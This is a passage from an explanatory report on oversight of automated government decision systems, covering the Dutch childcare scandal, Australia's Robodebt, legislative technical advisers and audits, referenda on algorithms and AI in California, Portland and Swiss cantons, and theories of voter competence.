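People outside parliament had to supply much of what MPs knew. Belasting & Douane Museum's *The exhibition texts in English* credits Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, with using crucial internal documents to expose the scandal. Reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws asked the questions that prompted the tax authority to change course in 2019. A few MPs, among them Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialist Party and Pieter Omtzigt of the governing Christian Democrats, kept asking about the same cases until they got better answers.

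Even the committee of inquiry, which questioned ministers under oath, had trouble getting documents. It had set a deadline of 1 September 2020, but the finance ministry delivered six folders that day, 14 two weeks later and another ten on 1 October. The committee had asked for any handwritten comments by ministers. Officials informally gave it some of these only a week before it published its report, and only because of a freedom of information request.

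The cabinet's resignation hurt its members less than it might seem. An election was already due two months later, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the most seats, and the same four parties formed the next government. Many voters presumably thought the scandal was terrible but cared more about the pandemic, or preferred Rutte to the alternatives. As with US governors and electricity prices, voters had only one vote to cover every issue.

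The second inquiry held 40 public hearings in 2023. Its report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("blind to people and law"), blames cabinet, courts and parliament. MPs had passed poor laws, failed to repair them and, together with journalists, helped drive the tougher policy on fraud. So for years, parents were raising the alarm with some of the people who had asked for the crackdown. An early election also interrupted this inquiry, and only three of the committee's eight members were left to finish the report.

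### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared two numbers and did a division. It used no machine learning, and such simple automation would not count as AI under the US government's definition. Any legislator could have checked its method by hand.

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment falls as their earnings rise. The tax office's income figures often covered a whole year. According to iTnews' *Govt rejects damning report on DHS' robodebt program*, the robodebt system matched the two sets of figures and automatically flagged discrepancies. People then had to explain these discrepancies, some of which dated as far back as 2010–11. If they did not provide payslips, the scheme often used income averaging, which assumed that they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

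For example, Ben works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. He then loses his job and correctly receives A$500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights, A$6,500 in all. Under simplified rules, his payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar he earns above A$150 a fortnight.

| | What happened in the 13 fortnights on benefits | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
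| Correct payment per fortnight | A$500 | A$75 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$425 |
| Total debt | A$0 | A$5,525 |

Income averaging works for people with a steady wage, but people who move in and out of work rarely have one. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the later public inquiry, singles out students because the academic year does not match the tax year.

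Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that Robodebt charged more than 400,000 people A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts. Not everyone paid, and the government wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023). In the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government elected in 2022 refers to more than 500,000 victims.

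| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging would need a change in the law |
| 2015 | The scheme starts as a pilot |
| September 2016 | The automated online system begins, and complaints flood in |
| June 2017 | A Senate committee recommends a halt, and the government refuses |
| July 2019 | The Senate opens a second inquiry |
| November 2019 | The government concedes a test case in the Federal Court and stops relying on averaging alone |
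| June 2020 | Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologises |
| June 2021 | The Federal Court approves a A$112 million class action settlement |
| May 2022 | The government loses the general election |
| July 2023 | A Royal Commission reports |
| June 2026 | The Federal Court approves a further A$475 million in compensation |

### How the alarms failed in Australia

Complaints about Robodebt were common and well known. Community Legal Centres Australia recounts in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected the use of averaging. But the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, and the department did not file appeals that could have led to a published ruling. People who won their cases got their money back, while the department kept sending the same letter to everyone else.

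Something similar happened in court when Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in 2019. The government recalculated it as zero, which left the judge with little to decide. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued her case and won. Settling individual cases kept the general question away from judges for years, though it is normally what people want an agency to do.

Opposition and minor-party senators had the votes to hold Senate inquiries, and they asked for the legal advice behind the scheme and for a February 2015 minute to the social services minister. The government claimed public interest immunity, on the ground that releasing the documents would do more harm than good. The Australian Government's *Government response fifth interim report* reproduces a demand that ministers hand over the minute or provide it in private. InnovationAus reported that ministers had by then refused to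 release key documents five times.

The Senate has strong formal powers over ministers, but in practice it can do little more than censure them or delay their bills. Its second inquiry was due to last four months, but the Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Centrelink's compliance program* lists six extensions, the last to May 2022.

After the government changed, the new one set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an independent inquiry with legal power to demand evidence. It issued 380 notices, received over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. It concluded that Morrison, as social services minister in 2015, knew of advice that the scheme needed new legislation but took a proposal to cabinet that said it did not, without asking why the advice had changed. Morrison rejects the finding. According to the Goulburn Post, the Commission also accused another minister,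 Alan Tudge, of using the media to discourage criticism, and said that a third, Christian Porter, should at least have asked to see the legal advice.

The new evidence led to more compensation for the victims. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) notes that the first settlement did not account for what the Commission later uncovered. The second gives about 125,000 people A$475 million, or A$3,800 each on average. Robodebt, which was meant to save money, has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

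Robodebt victims are still waiting for compensation, which is due before the end of 2026 and which ministers plan to exempt from tax, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, reports that the company that financed the class action has gone to an appeals court.

### Bad laws and bad choices

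In both countries, lawyers inside or advising the government identified the decisive flaw years before MPs could prove it. In the Netherlands, 33 months passed between Palmen's memo and the first compensation, and ten years between the State Advocate's advice and the end of the all-or-nothing approach. In Australia, almost five years passed between the first legal advice and the halt.

Dutch law deserves more of the blame than Australian law does. In 2004 the Council of State's advisers recommended a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused because exceptions would slow a system that had to handle claims in bulk, and the House considered adding the clause but dropped the idea. But ministers also had choices. Finance officials proposed a milder approach in late 2014, but the social affairs ministry resisted and neither minister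 pursued it. The cabinet ended the all-or-nothing approach by decree in December 2019. Ministers could say in their defence that earlier court rulings had left them very little room to change course, and that the Council of State did not reverse those rulings until October 2019.

Robodebt failed almost entirely because of choices made by ministers and officials. Parliament had required payments to depend on what people actually earned, and the scheme ignored that. Parliament made things worse in 2016 by abolishing a six-year time limit on recovering such debts, which left people facing demands covering years for which they had thrown away their payslips.

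The two parliaments had different tools, but both depended on the governing majority. The Dutch House can start an inquiry by a simple vote and compel ministers to testify, but parties that support the government usually hold most of the seats. Australia's Senate often has an opposition majority but struggles to enforce its demands, and only the government can set up a federal Royal Commission. Germany's rule is better because a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, its lower house, can force an inquiry, so the opposition does not need the government's permission.

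### Technical staff for legislators

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain scientific and technical questions to its members. The office produced about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to computer security. In 1995 a new Republican majority, looking for savings, ended the office's funding of about US$22 million a year. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

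Part of the work has since moved to the Government Accountability Office, which opened a science and technology team in 2019 and published a framework for auditing AI systems in 2021. This gives Congress some help, but auditors who check whether a programme works don't fully replace advisers who explain what a technology might do.

Several European parliaments have kept such advisers. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, writes short briefings for both houses. Since 1990, the German Bundestag has used outside scientists for longer studies. France's equivalent, founded in 1983, is made up of 18 deputies and 18 senators, who investigate technical subjects themselves with the help of staff. The Dutch parliament can draw on the Rathenau Institute, which has studied the social effects of technology since 1986.

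But the Rathenau Institute existed throughout the childcare scandal. Exposing Robodebt's faults required somebody who knew how casual workers are paid and could obtain the legal advice, not a computer scientist. In both cases, a good lawyer with access to the files would have helped MPs more than a machine learning expert.

The Dutch risk model is the exception, because no parent could have shown from her own letters that citizenship affected her score. Somebody had to examine the model itself. The data protection authority could do that because it had specialists and the legal power to demand the information. Legislators need both, and usually the easiest way to get them is through an auditor.

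Audits are a form of police-patrol oversight, which suits automated systems better than McCubbins and Schwartz's argument would suggest. If one in five of an agency's 100,000 debt notices is wrong, an auditor who checks 200 at random will find about 40 errors. Most of these will probably have the same few causes, because software errors tend to repeat. Such a sample is much more informative than seven letters a year. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that the Dutch government was using, without waiting for a scandal about each, and found that only three met all of its basic requirements.

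### What has changed since

The Netherlands added a hardship clause to its benefits law in 2020. Since 2021, ministers have published many of the official memos behind their letters to parliament, and the House has had a permanent committee on digital affairs. The government opened a public register of algorithms in 2022, and the data protection authority began coordinating the supervision of algorithms in 2023. These changes do more to address secrecy than to address problems in the benefits system. The second inquiry recommended abolishing that system and warned in 2024 that the same thing "could happen again tomorrow".

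In Australia, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a general law on automation in government services. Agencies would have to explain in plain language how they automate decisions, give people a clear way to seek review, and make their algorithms available to independent experts. The commission also proposed a body to audit automated decisions, the publication of important tribunal rulings on social security, and a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman.

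Services Australia, the agency that now runs the benefits system, says the government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. The government did not accept a separate proposal, made in the report's closing pages and not counted among the 56, to end the special exemption for cabinet documents in freedom of information law.

Progress on the accepted recommendations has been uneven. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, and parliament restored a council that reviews how administrative law is working. The government was still consulting on the general law on automation in early 2025. From 10 December 2026, a separate change to the Privacy Act will require agencies and many companies to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they make by computer. Someone in Ben's position could then find out that software had a part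 in their debt, but not whether it calculated the debt correctly.

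## Referenda on automated government

Advance approval and later inquiries both depend on politicians who are willing to act, whereas a referendum lets voters decide for themselves. Voters have rarely had the chance to decide on AI in government, and most votes described as verdicts on AI were partly or entirely about something else.

### How a question reaches the ballot

In California, citizens can propose a law by popular initiative. Its supporters write the text, and the state's attorney general writes the title and summary that voters see. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) explains that supporters of a proposed law for the November 2026 ballot had six months to collect signatures from 546,651 registered voters, or about 875,000 for an amendment to the state constitution. If most voters approve a measure, it becomes law as written, and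 the legislature usually can't change it without asking voters again. Of the 2,152 initiatives that Californians have proposed since 1911, 401 reached the ballot and 35% of those passed, which is about one in 15 of all proposals.

Californians can also challenge a law that the legislature has just passed. If opponents collect enough signatures within 90 days, the law goes on hold until voters decide. A yes vote lets the law take effect and a no vote cancels it, so the opponents campaign for a no vote. If they win, the legislature can write a different law or leave things as they were.

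In the Swiss canton of Zurich, an initiative needs 6,000 signatures. Supporters can submit a finished text or a general request, which states a demand in broad terms and leaves the drafting to the authorities. Parliament can add a counter-proposal, which is usually milder. If it does, voters decide whether to accept the initiative, whether to accept the counter-proposal, and which they prefer if both pass, since they can vote yes to both.

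| | California initiative | California petition against a law | Zurich general request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Its supporters | The legislature, before the petition | Its supporters, in broad terms |
| Effect of a yes | The text becomes law | The law takes effect | The authorities must draft a text |
| Effect of a no | Nothing changes | The new law disappears | Nothing changes |
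| Who settles the detail after a yes | Agencies and courts | Agencies and courts | Government and parliament, and then voters again |

Whoever writes the text of a referendum decides which options voters can choose from, much as an agency decides a legislature's options when it draws up a list of packages.

### Proposition 25 and cash bail

Many people arrested in the United States can leave jail before their trial if they pay bail, a sum they lose if they don't return to court. Those who can't afford bail often pay a bail company a fee to guarantee it, and those who can't afford the fee stay in jail. In August 2018 California passed a law, SB 10, that would have ended this system.

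Under SB 10, according to KQED, most people arrested for misdemeanours (less serious offences) would have gone home automatically, and people accused of violent felonies would generally have stayed in jail. Judges would have decided the cases in between, partly by using a risk assessment tool, which estimates how likely someone is to miss court or be arrested again. Each county would have chosen its own tool. These tools are often simple. The Public Safety Assessment, one of the best known, adds up points for nine facts, such as the person's age and past failures to appear in court.

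SB 10 would have closed down the bail industry in California, so bail companies collected more than half a million signatures for a petition against it. The law was due to take effect in October 2019, but the petition suspended it until the vote on Proposition 25 in November 2020. Even if the companies had lost the vote, they would have gained about 13 months of business.

Opponents of SB 10 won the referendum with 56% of the vote, according to EPIC, and the law never took effect. Headlines about the result emphasized different issues. Mother Jones ran *California Votes to Keep Cash Bail*, while EPIC, a privacy group that had campaigned on the dangers of risk assessment tools, ran *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020).

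### Why people voted no

Law enforcement groups joined the bail companies in opposing Proposition 25, as did Human Rights Watch, the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California and the state conference of the NAACP. The civil rights groups disliked cash bail but thought its replacement might be worse.

Part of their argument concerned the data. Suppose two men have sold drugs for years. One lives in a neighbourhood that police patrol daily and has three arrests, while the other lives in a quiet suburb and has none. A tool that counts past arrests will rate the first man a greater risk, although both committed the same crime. Because police arrest Black and Latino people more often, such a tool can carry the bias of past policing into new decisions, as a fraud model does when it is trained on investigators' past suspicions.

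The other part concerned judges, and would have been a problem even with a perfectly unbiased tool. Under cash bail, a family or a charity can raise the money to get someone out. SB 10 would have removed that option for anyone a judge decided to keep in jail, and opponents expected judges to keep nearly everyone with a medium or high score there.

Supporters didn't claim that the tools were fair. John Bauters of Californians for Safety and Justice, which backed the law, told Mother Jones that it wouldn't eliminate racism but was a significant step towards doing so. He pointed KQED to a Public Policy Institute of California study that found more than 142,000 people a year would spend less time in jail.

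Anyone who wanted to end cash bail without introducing risk tools had nothing to vote for.

| | Cash bail | Risk assessment tools |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Ends | Every county must use one |
| No | Stays | Counties may use them if they wish |

This missing option was realistic. Mother Jones notes that New York had cut back cash bail without using risk tools, basing release mostly on the type of crime. New Jersey had nearly abolished cash bail and let judges use the tools.

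The result is therefore a poor guide to what Californians thought of algorithms. Of every 100 voters, about 44 voted yes and 56 voted no. If seven of those 56 objected only to the tools, the same law without the tools would have passed, provided that it kept its existing supporters. If only two did, it would still have failed, and the result is consistent with both cases. The ballot title also described the new arrangement only as a "system based on public safety and flight risk", without mentioning software.

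### What California lost with the law

The no vote also left the tools in use in the many counties that already relied on them to set bail and to decide who could use pretrial services. According to Mother Jones, SB 10 would have required each county to publish every factor in its tool's calculation, and there would have been yearly reports on whether people of colour were jailed disproportionately often. People who voted no because they distrusted the tools therefore helped to defeat requirements to disclose more about them.

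The loss was smaller than it first appears because the 2020 vote did not repeal SB 36, a separate California law passed in 2019. SB 36 requires local agencies that use these tools to publish how the tools score people and to test their accuracy at least every three years. Unlike SB 10, it does not require counties to stop using cash bail.

In March 2021 the California Supreme Court addressed some of what voters had left open, ruling that judges may not keep people in jail only because they can't afford bail. Under this arrangement, which neither side in the campaign had offered voters, judges now have to consider what a person can pay and whether something other than money would bring them back to court.

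### Portland's simpler question

On the same day in November 2020, voters in Portland, Maine, answered a much clearer question, whether to ban city officials, including the police, from using facial recognition. About two thirds voted for the ban.

The city council had already passed a ban that August. The initiative, proposed by a left-wing campaign group, made the ban easier to enforce by letting people sue the city over violations. It also made the ban harder to reverse, because Portland's council can't repeal or amend a successful initiative for five years without another public vote. In 2021 the state legislature restricted the use of facial recognition by public bodies throughout Maine, with exceptions for investigating serious crimes.

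Portland's result is easier to interpret than California's because the measure concerned one government's use of one technology. A yes vote meant that officials should not use it. Voters didn't need to understand error rates, although some may have considered them. The city said it was not using facial recognition, so the measure did not take a tool away from officials or require any department to rehire staff.

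A ban is also the easiest kind of rule to put on a ballot. Portland's voters did not have to decide how often a system should be allowed to misidentify someone, or who should check its results. If the city wanted software to help decide who receives housing support, few people would want an outright ban or unlimited use, so a yes-or-no question would not let most voters express their view.

### Digital integrity in Geneva and Neuchâtel

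Swiss voters have considered a broader principle, a right to "digital integrity". The idea came from Alexis Roussel, a former president of the Swiss Pirate Party, which campaigns on digital rights. The Swiss constitution already protects people's physical and mental integrity, and he wanted similar protection for their lives online. If someone misused your data, you could then claim for harm to you as a person and not only as its owner.

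Voters added the right to digital integrity to the cantonal constitution in Geneva in June 2023 and in Neuchâtel in November 2024, with more than 90% voting yes in both cantons. The Swiss Times' *Neuchâtel enshrines the right to digital integrity* (2024) reports that 40,817 people in Neuchâtel voted yes and 3,789 voted no, or 91.51% in favour on a turnout of 28.74%. Neuchâtel's parliament had approved the text by 66 votes to 29, with three abstentions, and only one party, the small Christian EDU, asked voters to reject it.

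These majorities are weak evidence of what voters think about automated decisions. According to Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right*, both texts cover protection against misuse of data, the right to be forgotten online and the right to an offline life, which means that public services can never become entirely digital. On this description, neither text includes a right to have a human decide your case. A claimant like Ana could insist on applying for her housing allowance on paper, but the agency could still have a computer score her answers.

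Alexander Barclay, Geneva's delegate for digital policy, told Swissinfo that judges would work out the meaning of the right to digital integrity over time. He thought that was sensible, since a detailed definition would soon be out of date. But it means Geneva's voters approved the wording and left the courts to decide what it requires. Pascal Mahon, a law professor at the University of Neuchâtel, thinks the federal constitution already covers most violations of digital integrity, in which case the vote may have changed very little.

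### What Zurich was asked

The Pirate Party brought a more ambitious version of the idea to Zurich, where it submitted over 9,800 valid signatures in August 2024. Its initiative demanded six specific rights, including one "not to be judged by a machine".

Parliament's committee on the canton and its municipalities had some sympathy for the aim but thought the wording too absolute. It backed a counter-proposal by eight votes to seven. The comparison below translates both texts from the committee's report, Kantonsrat Zürich's *Antrag der Kommission für Staat und Gemeinden vom 11. April 2025* (2025).

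| Subject | Initiative | Counter-proposal |
|---|---|---|
| General principle | A fundamental right to digital integrity | The canton safeguards fundamental rights in the digital sphere |
| Automated decisions | A right not to be judged by a machine | As a rule, a person and not only an algorithm decides when a decision restricts constitutional rights |
| Surveillance | A right not to be monitored, measured and analysed | A right in principle not to be permanently monitored, measured and analysed |
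| Offline access | A right to an offline life | A right to use government services by analogue means, with exceptions by law |
| Security | A right to information security | The same |
| Old data | A right to be forgotten | Nothing |
| Consent | Protection from use of data about one's digital life without consent | Nothing |

Both texts were general requests. If either had passed, the authorities would still have had to draft an article for the cantonal constitution. Voters would then have had to approve the article, because constitutional changes in Zurich always go to a popular vote.

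That second text would have settled the questions that matter most to someone like Ana, including whether a machine has judged her when software flags her claim and a caseworker then refuses it. The initiative did not explain this. The counter-proposal had a gap similar to the one in Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, because a decision isn't "only" an algorithm's if an official approves it, even after a glance at the file. The counter-proposal's protection also applied only to decisions that restrict constitutional rights, which might not include refusing a housing allowance.

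Neither text could have restricted private companies. In its *Antrag des Regierungsrates vom 11. Dezember 2024* (2024), the cantonal government (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich) explained that federal law covers how companies handle personal data, so the new right would have bound only cantonal and municipal authorities. But many of the campaigners' own reasons concerned companies, including some that analyse people closely enough to predict how they will vote.

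### Zurich says no twice

On 30 November 2025, Zurich's voters rejected both texts. University of Fribourg's *Kantonale Volksabstimmungen vom 30. November 2025* (2025) gives the results.

| Question | Result | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the initiative? | 74.61% no | 46.18% |
| Accept the counter-proposal? | 55.63% no | 45.47% |
| Which, if both pass? | 72.06% for the counter-proposal | 45.10% |

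Several politicians had expected the opposite. In the parliamentary debate recorded in Kantonsrat Zürich's *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2025), Benjamin Krähenmann of the Greens told the right-wing parties that they faced a crushing defeat, because over 90% of voters in Geneva and Neuchâtel had said yes. Tina Deplazes of the Centre party was also sure that most Zurich voters would support the idea.

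Parliament had rejected the initiative by 170 votes to 5 and supported the counter-proposal by 100 to 75. The Swiss People's Party and the Liberals (FDP), which opposed both, argued that the matter belonged at federal level and warned that running paper and digital services side by side would be expensive. The Liberals also objected to cantons having different rules, and had wanted the counter-proposal to make digital services the norm.

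The other parties mostly backed the counter-proposal. Nicola Yuste, a Social Democrat, said that, as far as was known, no authority in the canton left decisions about people's lives entirely to an algorithm, but that legislators should set limits in advance. Gabriel Mäder of the Green Liberals pointed out that the government had named child protection, child maintenance and criminal prosecution as areas where AI had great potential. He wanted decisions in such fields to be traceable and regularly checked.

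The cantonal government recommended voting no on both proposals. Jacqueline Fehr, the minister responsible, told parliament that an unlimited right to be forgotten would have meant destroying the files on children and adults whom Swiss authorities forcibly placed in institutions and on farms for much of the twentieth century. Historians could investigate these placements only because the files still existed. Fehr thought it was better to weigh rights against each other in ordinary laws, which can set exceptions and time limits.

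The government thought the milder text was too weak. In a presentation before the vote, Kanton Zürich's *Kantonale Volksabstimmung Vorlagen vom 30.11.2025* (2025), it argued that people hoped the canton would regulate private companies, which the canton couldn't do. The government also wrote the official explanation for voters, except for the section on the parliamentary minority's view, which parliament's leadership wrote.

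These are politicians' reasons, and voters may have had others. The right not to be judged by a machine can't fully explain the result, since the counter-proposal contained only a weak version of it and still lost. Party support seems a more likely cause. Nearly every party in Geneva and Neuchâtel recommended voting yes, while in Zurich two large parties and the government opposed even the milder counter-proposal. Swiss voters were also divided that autumn over a law on electronic identity, which passed with only 50.4% of the vote, according to gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse September 2025* (2025).

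The results do not even show that most Zurich voters opposed new digital rights. About 25% accepted the initiative and 44% accepted the counter-proposal. The share who accepted at least one of the two was 44% if everyone who accepted the initiative also accepted the counter-proposal, and almost 70% if nobody accepted both. The true figure is probably nearer 44%, because people who wanted any such right had good reason to vote yes to both.

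### OpenAI's California initiative

The best-known attempt to hold a public vote on AI itself concerned children's chatbots. In October 2025 Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, filed a California initiative on AI and children, and in December OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, filed another. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems. Under both initiatives, if the two passed, only the one with more yes votes would take effect. A company can use such a clause to defeat a stricter measure by winning more votes for its own, without persuading anyone to vote against the stricter one.

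OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals on 9 January 2026. According to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*, the merged measure would limit what chatbots may show to minors, ban the sale of minors' data without parental consent, and require independent safety audits reported to the state attorney general. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the merged text itself and called the measure the most comprehensive of its kind in the country.

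Some children's safety campaigners disagreed. EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that asked OpenAI in March to withdraw the initiative. The coalition argued that its protections were too narrow, that it would limit families' ability to sue, and that companies should not write the rules for harms they cause. The coalition had some reason to be suspicious, since OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill in the previous legislative session, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. The governor vetoed that bill in October 2025.

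The initiative was not on the ballot in November 2026, but an initiative can influence legislation without reaching a vote. California lets supporters withdraw a measure before the election, so they can offer to drop it if legislators pass a bill they like. The threat of taking a measure to voters is more convincing from a company that can afford hundreds of thousands of signatures and then a statewide campaign.

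If the measure had passed, it would have given parents some control over their children's chatbots, but it would not have changed how California's public agencies use AI to decide claims, set bail or investigate families.

### Votes on data centres

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described local measures on data centres as the closest AI came to the ballot in the November 2026 elections. Data centres house the computers that AI companies need to train and run their models. Beck (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360 that voters broadly opposed new data centres, and that Ohio voters obstructed projects by Amazon, Meta and other companies.

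Some of the measures were outright bans or moratoriums, while others only required approval for new projects or changed zoning rules. According to the Cato Institute, 21 of the restrictions that passed were in Ohio, so the overall results depend partly on one state. The institute opposes a national ban on data centres but thinks local communities should be free to refuse them.

People can object to a data centre because of its noise, its water use or its effect on their electricity bills, without a view on AI. Others may have voted against a data centre because they fear AI and had no more direct way to vote against it. In Ohio, 55% of voters told pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, although in a national poll in October, fewer than 1% had called them the most important issue.

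These votes concerned land and infrastructure, not the use of AI in government. A county that bans data centres can still run its fraud-detection model on computers in another state, while one that hosts a data centre might have caseworkers check every claim by hand.

### Questions that voters have not had

Few of these votes directly concerned a government's power to use software in decisions about individuals. Portland's did, but only for one technology. Proposition 25 addressed that power only as part of a larger change to bail, and Zurich's texts addressed it in general terms. San Francisco's Proposition E loosened the rules for police technology but also covered car chases and paperwork. Voters in none of these places set a limit on how many innocent people a system could flag, or decided whether an agency must keep enough staff to work without the system.

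Some of these choices would fit easily on a ballot. For example, voters in Ana's country could decide whether the housing agency may stop a payment because of a score alone, or only after a caseworker has found evidence. The question concerns the software's role, not its accuracy, so the answer would still make sense after the agency replaced the model. Most people can also imagine having their own payments stopped.

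A limit on wrongful flags is harder to put to a vote. Voters could understand a rule such as "no more than ten innocent people flagged for each extra fraud caught", but they would also need to know how much fraud the agency would miss under it, and that estimate might change before polling day. If the limit came from an initiative in California, the legislature might need another statewide vote to correct it. Zurich's two-stage procedure suits this kind of question better. Voters could first demand a limit, then vote on a figure after the government had published estimates for several options.

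The drafters would also have to say what happens if the measure fails. Some Californians voted no to keep algorithms out of bail decisions, but the result kept cash bail and left in place the algorithms that counties were already using. For a fraud system, a no vote could require the agency to switch the software off or return with a better proposal, or it could let the agency carry on as before, and voters can't sensibly choose until they know which.

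## How voters judge technical questions

An American voter who spent one hour a year on each of the 445 high-impact AI uses that federal agencies reported for 2025 would need about eleven 40-hour weeks, and that would not cover the systems her state and city run. In an hour, she could read a summary of what a system does and how often it makes mistakes, but she couldn't check whether the summary was right.

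A legislature can divide up the work. One full-time staff member, working about 1,800 hours a year, could spend four hours on each of the 445 systems and brief every legislator on what she learned. Voters have no staff, so most of them will know little about any technical question they vote on. The harm this does depends on how their mistakes combine and whom they listen to.

### Why it makes sense not to know

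Economists call it rational ignorance when people don't learn about something because the benefit wouldn't justify the effort. Suppose the right result in a vote on a fraud-detection system is worth €100 to each of a million people. An hour's reading raises one voter's chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 60%, and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. Her expected financial gain from that hour is a thousandth of a cent. She might still spend an evening comparing phones, because she will certainly get the phone she chooses.

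A voter who cares about everyone else has more reason to spend an hour reading up on a referendum, because the hour is worth €10 when she counts the benefit to all million people. Someone with a sense of duty may well do this once, but very few people would do it 445 times.

In a reply to the political scientist Arthur Lupia, Econlib (2006) grants that people would know more about politics if somebody paid them for correct answers. But nobody does, so a surprise quiz without a reward is a better guide than a paid one to what voters will know on polling day.

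### How poor guesses can make a good decision

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved that a large group of mediocre judges can be very reliable. His jury theorem applies when a group votes by majority between two options, one of which is correct. As 1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) explains, it assumes that voters are independent, meaning each examines the evidence and decides alone, and competent, meaning each is more likely than not to be right.

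Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. In the table, every voter has the same chance of being right. Each figure for 101 voters, for example, is the total probability that at least 51 of them are right.

| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter has a 55% chance | Majority is right if each voter has a 45% chance |
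|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | More than 99.9% | Less than 0.1% |

Voters' random mistakes largely cancel out, so in a big enough group even a slight lean towards one answer, right or wrong, decides the vote.

Technical questions can easily produce the second kind of lean. Someone who hears only that a fraud model is right nine times out of ten will probably assume that most people it flags are cheats, although in the earlier low-threshold example most were innocent. If most voters make that mistake, adding more voters makes the wrong result more likely.

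Some evidence suggests that ignorance shifts people's policy preferences in particular directions in politics generally. Econlib cites research by Scott Althaus and others showing that people with similar backgrounds but different levels of political knowledge want systematically different policies. If ignorance caused only random errors, the well informed and the badly informed would want the same policies on average.

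The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer, so it covers technical judgements but not value choices. The reason to follow the majority on a value choice is that people are entitled to decide it, not that a large group will probably find the truth.

### When everyone reads the same thing

Real voters are rarely independent. Suppose that 21 of the 101 voters vote as the same newspaper recommends, and that the newspaper is also right 55% of the time. The majority's chance of being right falls from 84% to about 58%. When the newspaper is wrong, at least 51 of the other 80 voters have to be right to outvote its readers, which happens only about 7% of the time. If all 101 follow the newspaper, the majority is right 55% of the time, the same as a single voter.

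A shared source can help voters if it is accurate enough. If all 101 voters follow an auditor who is right 90% of the time, their majority will also be right 90% of the time, compared with 84% when they judged by themselves. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. One reason is that voters often share the evidence that would make them competent.

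This tension is severe for government AI because nearly everything the public knows about a fraud-detection model may come from one audit, or from the agency that wants to use it. If the audit missed a bias, millions of people would rely on the same mistake.

### Voting by endorsement

A voter can find out who supports a measure instead of studying it. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, tested how well this works using a 1988 California vote. Car insurance had become expensive, the legislature had failed to agree on a remedy, and voters faced five competing initiatives. Together they covered no-fault insurance, discounts for good drivers and limits on lawyers' fees, and the campaigns cost more than $80 million.

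Lupia asked people leaving the polls which measures would introduce which policies, what position the insurance industry took on each measure, and how they had voted. He could then compare well-informed voters with two groups of badly informed ones, those who knew the industry's position and those who didn't.

Badly informed voters who knew the insurance industry's position differed from well-informed voters by less than three percentage points on all five ballot measures. The gaps were much bigger for badly informed voters who didn't know the industry's position. The gap was 49 points on Proposition 103, which the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader supported. A driver who wanted cheaper insurance didn't need to read a measure's text if she knew that insurers opposed it.

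Lupia's figures slightly overstate how well the shortcut works. His knowledge score gave people credit for leaving wrong answers blank, so someone who guessed could look well informed. Under stricter scoring of the same answers, the pattern holds but the match is less close, with gaps of 3 to 8 points for badly informed voters who knew the industry's position and 11 to 36 points for those who did not.

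Lupia's argument also has a gap. He counts a voter as competent if she makes the same choice she would have made with more information. But his survey compared different people without recording what each of them wanted from insurance reform, and two groups can vote alike without either getting what it wants.

### Cues that mislead

Lupia (2004), in *Models from: The Democratic Dilemma*, uses a model from his work with Mathew McCubbins to explain when advice helps a voter. A speaker tells the voter which of two options is better for her, and he may lie. If he knows the answer, he tells the truth when he shares her interests and misleads her when he wants the opposite result. She will follow his advice only if she thinks that he probably shares her interests and that he may know something she doesn't.

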